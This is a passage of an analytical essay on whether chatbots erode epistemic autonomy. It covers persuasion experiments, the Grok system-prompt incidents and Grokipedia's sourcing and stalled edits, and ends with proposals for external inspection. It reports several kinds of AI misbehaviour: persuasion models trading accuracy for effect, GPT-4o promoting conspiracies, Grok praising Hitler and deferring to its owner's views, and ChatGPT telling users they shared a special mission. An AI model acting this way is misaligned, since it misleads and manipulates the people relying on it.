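Experiments on brainstorming come closer to testing whether AI makes people think alike. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people came up with ideas using ChatGPT, a web search or no aid. The original researchers had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. Meincke and his colleagues measured how similar the ideas in each group were to one another, and found significantly less diversity with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. When people were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine of those who used ChatGPT independently gave theirs the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

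As in the voting example, each person did better and the group became less varied. The experimenters decided who used what, so the result is better evidence of cause than Pew's. But the participants used an early version of ChatGPT, and they were inventing toys rather than forming beliefs. If nine people independently say that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, their agreement is not a problem. Variety is valuable when a question has many good answers, or when the shared answer might be false.

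### Persuasion and correction

Conversations with AI can also change opinions that people already hold. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues instructed 19 AI models to persuade almost 77,000 British adults in conversations about political issues. They compared people's views before and after, and assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Further training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual had a much smaller effect.

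The models were most persuasive when they packed in factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. About 62% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to do this, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models were not neutral, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary use shifts political views in one direction. It is relevant to epistemic autonomy because the participants were apparently responding to evidence, as people who think for themselves should, but had no practical way to check a stream of claims in the middle of a conversation.

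The same responsiveness can work in favour of truth. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true. A list of websites would hardly have answered each person's reasons so directly, and the result is hard to describe as a loss of independent judgement.

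In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. So the conversations helped people when the model's claims were true, but participants' own scrutiny did little to protect them from false claims.

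Ordinary chatbots, not instructed to persuade, did well in an August 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The test was small, and propaganda that fact-checkers already know about may be easier to catch, but the result counts against the essay's assumption that people are better off with a list of websites.

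Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer depends on what people would otherwise have done. Someone who would have read three good articles may be worse off asking a chatbot, while someone who would have believed the first post on social media is probably better off. Bailey and Schneider compare using a chatbot with careful use of a search engine, the comparison most favourable to their case.

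### The boiling frog

In her 2025 article *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider argues that the damage may come too gradually for people to notice. She calls this the "boiling frog problem", after the story that a frog in slowly heating water stays put until it dies, though she notes that real frogs apparently jump out.

Schneider argues that several factors combine to gradually increase chatbots' influence on users' judgement. People rely on chatbots despite their hallucinations and opacity. They also tell chatbots private things and treat them as friends, and so trust them more. Companies can build profiles of users' personalities and adapt the chatbot's language to each person, drawing on techniques that social media companies have used to hold attention. When Schneider asked ChatGPT to describe her, it accurately gave her results for several standard personality tests that she had not taken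 in the chat, and she found that it had stored her political views. She does not accuse OpenAI of exploiting this information, but thinks that an unscrupulous company could.

Schneider's case study from early 2025 also bears on groupthink. Over about a month, dozens of people sent her and other experts conversations in which ChatGPT had apparently claimed to be "waking up". It had encouraged the users to feel that they and the chatbot were on a special mission. Schneider calls this uniqueness an illusion, since similar prompts could have produced the same behaviour in possibly millions of other conversations. People can therefore become more alike while each feels singled out. The case is odd evidence of a slow boil, though, because it developed within weeks and the users were concerned enough to write to her.

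Steven Gubka, whose suggestion led to Schneider's four conditions for justification, replied in *Frogs or Sleepwalkers? Sycophants or Props?*, which SERRC posted on 30 October 2025. He observes that the threat to autonomy she describes concerns both knowledge, for example when a chatbot gives people unreliable information, and freedom from manipulation, for example when it gives them incentives to act against their own interests.

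In their 2023 essay, Bailey and Schneider expected even a neutral model to undermine individual decision-making, although a neutral, accurate chatbot would neither misinform nor manipulate people. Lack of practice could still have that effect. Near the end of her 2025 article, Schneider suggests that people who hand over analysis and problem-solving to AI may gradually lose the ability to do them.

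If people don't notice the loss, researchers can't rely on asking them about it and have to measure how well they do without the AI after getting used to it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this with doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and the result may not apply to chatbots, since the tool only marks suspicious spots on a screen. But this is the kind of evidence needed to test the boiling frog claim. It will be harder to get for political or moral judgement, where researchers have no agreed right answers against which to measure a decline.

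## Control by a chatbot's owner and the proposed remedies

People could lose the habit of judging for themselves even if the company behind their chatbot had only good intentions. Bailey and Schneider also warn about owners who want a chatbot to promote a particular view. They had no clear example in 2023, but there have since been several involving the chatbot that Musk announced as TruthGPT.

### Where an owner can intervene

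The slowest way for an owner to slant a chatbot's answers is to choose its training text. A company that wants its chatbot to speak well of a new dam can leave out reports about the villages the dam flooded, or repeat favourable articles. Changing the message later takes more training, and outsiders can rarely prove a slant without seeing the text.

Human feedback is a second route, which Schneider adds to the warning in her own 2025 article. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices, usually with the formula

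P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the company's guidelines lead raters to prefer a flattering answer about the dam 80% of the time. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the chatbot used to give both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, full training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(1.39/0.5), or about 16. A 4-to-1 preference among raters has become 16 to 1 in the answers. With a weight of 2 the odds would only be 2 to 1, so the company can strengthen or weaken the slant without consulting the raters again.

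The quickest way for an owner to control a chatbot is to change its system prompt, the instructions in ordinary language that software places before every conversation. An employee can do this in minutes without changing the model's parameters. Anyone who can read the prompt can find a slanted instruction in it, despite the model's opacity.

### Grok after TruthGPT

Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023 and built it into X, his social network. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

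On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about, in replies to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning. It did not name the person, and outsiders have no way to check who it was. The company promised to publish the instructions, require a review of every change and monitor Grok around the clock. If xAI's account is true, the incident confirms Bailey and Schneider's remark that anyone with access could introduce a slant.

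Grok also contradicted its owner. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and added, "Working on it." A few days later he said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result. Even with strong views and full access, Musk had not got the chatbot he wanted, but he could keep trying by changing its training text.

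In early July the published instructions told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed that line from the instructions and apologised. It blamed different instructions, which an update had activated for 16 hours. These told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. Presumably nobody at xAI wanted this. An owner can evidently change how a chatbot behaves without being able to control the result, and the review that xAI had promised in May did not prevent the mistake.

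That month, users noticed that the newest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contested question. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions and looked for the company's or Musk's instead. If so, Grok deferred to its owner without being told to, and publishing its instructions would not have revealed this.

Yet Grok is a fairly good fact-checker. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, says in Klonick, DiResta and Patja's *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (2026) that the answers are "often actually not bad" and that people who distrust professional fact-checkers trust Grok. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand tested Grok on 100 posts in *@Grok Is This True?* (2025). Its replies on X agreed with professional fact-checkers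 about 55% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. Grok was also more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate than Democrats', which would be surprising if it simply repeated Musk's politics.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia is the nearest thing to Musk's rewriting of human knowledge. xAI launched the encyclopedia, whose articles Grok writes, on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis copied 883,858 of its articles within three days, 99.8% of the total, and matched them by title with English Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing roughly what it was about. They measured the similarity of two passages by the cosine of the angle between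 their lists, (a·b)/(|a||b|), which is 1 when both lists point the same way.

A notice crediting Wikipedia appeared on 56% of the articles, and their average similarity to it was 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, though some of these also copied Wikipedia word for word, including a grammatical error in the entry on an Indian power station. Articles about elected officials and controversial topics resembled Wikipedia less than other articles did.

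So Grokipedia departed further from Wikipedia where a slant would matter most. But the cosine doesn't measure the direction of the change. "The minister took the bribe" and "the minister refused the bribe" would probably score as quite similar. The citations are more informative. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 web domains whose reliability they have often discussed, and Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against it.

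| Rating on Wikipedia's list | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Generally reliable", share of citations | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| "Generally unreliable", share of citations | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| "Blacklisted", share of citations | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Bad sources make up a larger share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles are also longer and cite about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one but cannot explain the larger share. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among tens of millions of citations.

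Musk's supporters can object that the list is Wikipedia's own. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became its critic, attributes the editors' preference for CNN over The Federalist to partisan bias. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used scores that combine several expert ratings of news sites. Domains scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. This answers the objection for anyone who trusts those experts, but Sanger's allies may not trust them. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organisation behind Wikipedia.

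PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, read a sample of Grokipedia articles and found that text differing from Wikipedia's often lacked citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Other changes were improvements. Triedman and Mantzarlis found the entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David more readable than Wikipedia's, and DiResta described her own entry as "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane".

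Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which reports an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research group. Grok later stopped reviewing suggestions, as DiResta and Ronald Robertson report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026). Some suggestions had been waiting for over six weeks, though Grok had once decided within minutes. To check whether the delay affected only sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson submitted a plain fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time, and that suggestion was also left waiting.

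They then typed the 10,000 most common words in article titles into the site's search box and collected the more than 300,000 popular pages it suggested. Readers or Grok had suggested 225,496 edits to 34,519 of these pages. DiResta and Robertson found no decisions from the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none of the article text had changed.

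The halt affected the largest political entries of both US parties as well as a second-division football club, so it was probably not an attempt to promote a political view. But it shows that an owner can stop correcting a reference work without telling its readers. The record of past corrections was unreliable too. xAI's software had apparently rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, and the log then showed many accepted edits as rejected because the passages they referred to could no longer be found. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, it listed nine of ten accepted edits as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. Grokipedia had a public edit history, as Wikipedia does, but its owner's software could rewrite that history. On 30 September, the Turkish technology site CHIP Online reported in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) that Grok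 had begun checking some entries and handling suggestions again.

Grokipedia's errors can also reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a count by the web-search analytics company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, mostly those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. This is a small instance of the interaction between AI systems that Bailey and Schneider predicted in 2023. Schneider fears a loop in which chatbots learn falsehoods from one another and then publish more of them. Her 2026 article on the "global brain" goes further and argues that people and AI systems are becoming, or will become, parts of a single network. The Ahrefs count supports the first step of the loop, because it shows one system's text turning up in another's answers, but it is not evidence of a global brain.

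### What would have caught the changes

Bailey and Schneider offer few remedies. They ask people to treat the matter as one of AI safety and to keep relying on their own discernment. They also report that Altman, Marcus and several members of Congress want legislation, but they don't say what a law should contain. People could notice "MechaHitler" through discernment alone, but a user who asks a question once and gets a smooth answer can't tell that the chatbot answered differently last week.

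Bailey (2023) had been more specific two months earlier in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, a note addressed to US intelligence agencies. He wrote that before an agency uses any AI system, it should make sure that the system's decisions are explainable, that its behaviour fits human ethical standards and that people can control it. The agencies already relied on a person to oversee every AI decision, but Bailey doubted that this could last once AI systems became faster and began feeding into one another. Taken literally, his explainability condition would still exclude every large chatbot at the end of 2026. It also would not have applied to the May and July incidents, because xAI changed the instructions of a chatbot that was already in use.

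Schneider's 2025 article ends with six measures:

- more research on chatbots and knowledge;
- mandatory external safety boards, independent of the companies, that regularly inspect how widely used models behave;
- rules that make companies pass users' problems quickly to their own safety experts and to the board;
- international safety agreements;
- clearer user agreements, which explain what goes into a user's profile;
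- better public education about AI.

The external boards come closest to what was needed in the Grok cases, because they would keep inspecting a chatbot after its release. But a board that visited every three months would have found nothing wrong in May or July, so it would have to test continuously. It could, for example, put 500 varied questions to Grok every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones. If a new instruction distorted a random 1% of answers, the chance of the test missing all of them would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. An instruction about one politician could still go undetected if none of the 500 questions concerned that politician. The board would therefore also need a copy of every change to the instructions, kept where the company cannot alter it. Schneider's examples of what boards should review include psychological profiling and vulnerability to attack, but she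 mentions neither standing instructions nor political slant.

Her rule about users' problems would have been more useful for Grokipedia. One frequent contributor complained in mid-June that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days. He wrote that someone he took for an xAI employee had acknowledged the complaint but had no news for him. A board that received such complaints could have demanded an explanation.

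In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Angelin Hila (2024) proposes sharing the work more widely, across three levels. Individuals would learn to use chatbots for understanding and not just for quick results, institutions such as public libraries would spread good habits, and organisations or legislators would set binding rules. One proposed rule would have companies build norms into their models so that chatbots steer users away from harmful shortcuts. A chatbot that asks a student to attempt the problem first may well do her good. But the company would steer her through the same training and instructions that it could use to promote a particular view, so someone would still have to check which norms it had built in.

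Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would give outsiders more power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the leading AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a company might get the access to closed models that Schneider's boards would need. Schneider does not say whether her boards could stop a company from doing anything. However, Amodei is mainly concerned with the dangers of building increasingly powerful models. A power to block training would not stop someone from editing a chatbot's instructions, because that requires no training.

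### Whether the inspectors would decide what is true

A board that marked Grok's political answers right or wrong would be deciding what is true, which Bailey and Schneider do not want a chatbot to do. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* makes a related objection to using AI to filter misinformation. To know that the claims a filter removes are false, its designers need to know that the filter is reliable, and to know that, they need to know that those claims are false. They can avoid this circle by checking election dates or football results independently, but that is harder for the disputed questions on which people most want a filter. Relying on expert consensus doesn't solve this problem, because experts tend to agree on the easier questions and someone has to choose which experts count.

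The United States government has already taken on part of this role. On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after the "MechaHitler" posts, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Companies may still sell other models to everyone else. But officials now have to judge whether a model is neutral, and they work for a president who has his own views on what counts as neutral. That September, the government's purchasing agency made Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

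The order also contains a more modest rule that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can help show that it complies by disclosing its standing instructions. An inspector could enforce this rule without deciding who spreads misinformation. In February 2025, the inspector would only have had to report that Grok was instructed to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump. External boards could likewise publish what a company had changed and how the answers differed afterwards. They would still have to choose which questions to test, so a board that didn't ask about vaccines would miss any slant on them.

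*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues for having many people who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another, with AI as just one more source. Grok's record partly supports this, since ordinary users, journalists and outside researchers exposed most of its problems. Competition alone is less promising. Sanger has proposed that Wikipedia carry parallel articles with declared viewpoints, perhaps a "pro-life" and a "pro-choice" entry on an abortion topic. A reader who opened both would see the disagreement, but one who opened only her own side's entry would be in the kind of bubble Bailey and Schneider fear.

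Outside critics also need access to what they criticise. xAI's public feed of Grokipedia edits had stopped working by early March 2026, so DiResta and Robertson had to reconstruct the record from search suggestions and archived pages. They published their findings on 5 August, 103 days after the last corrections.
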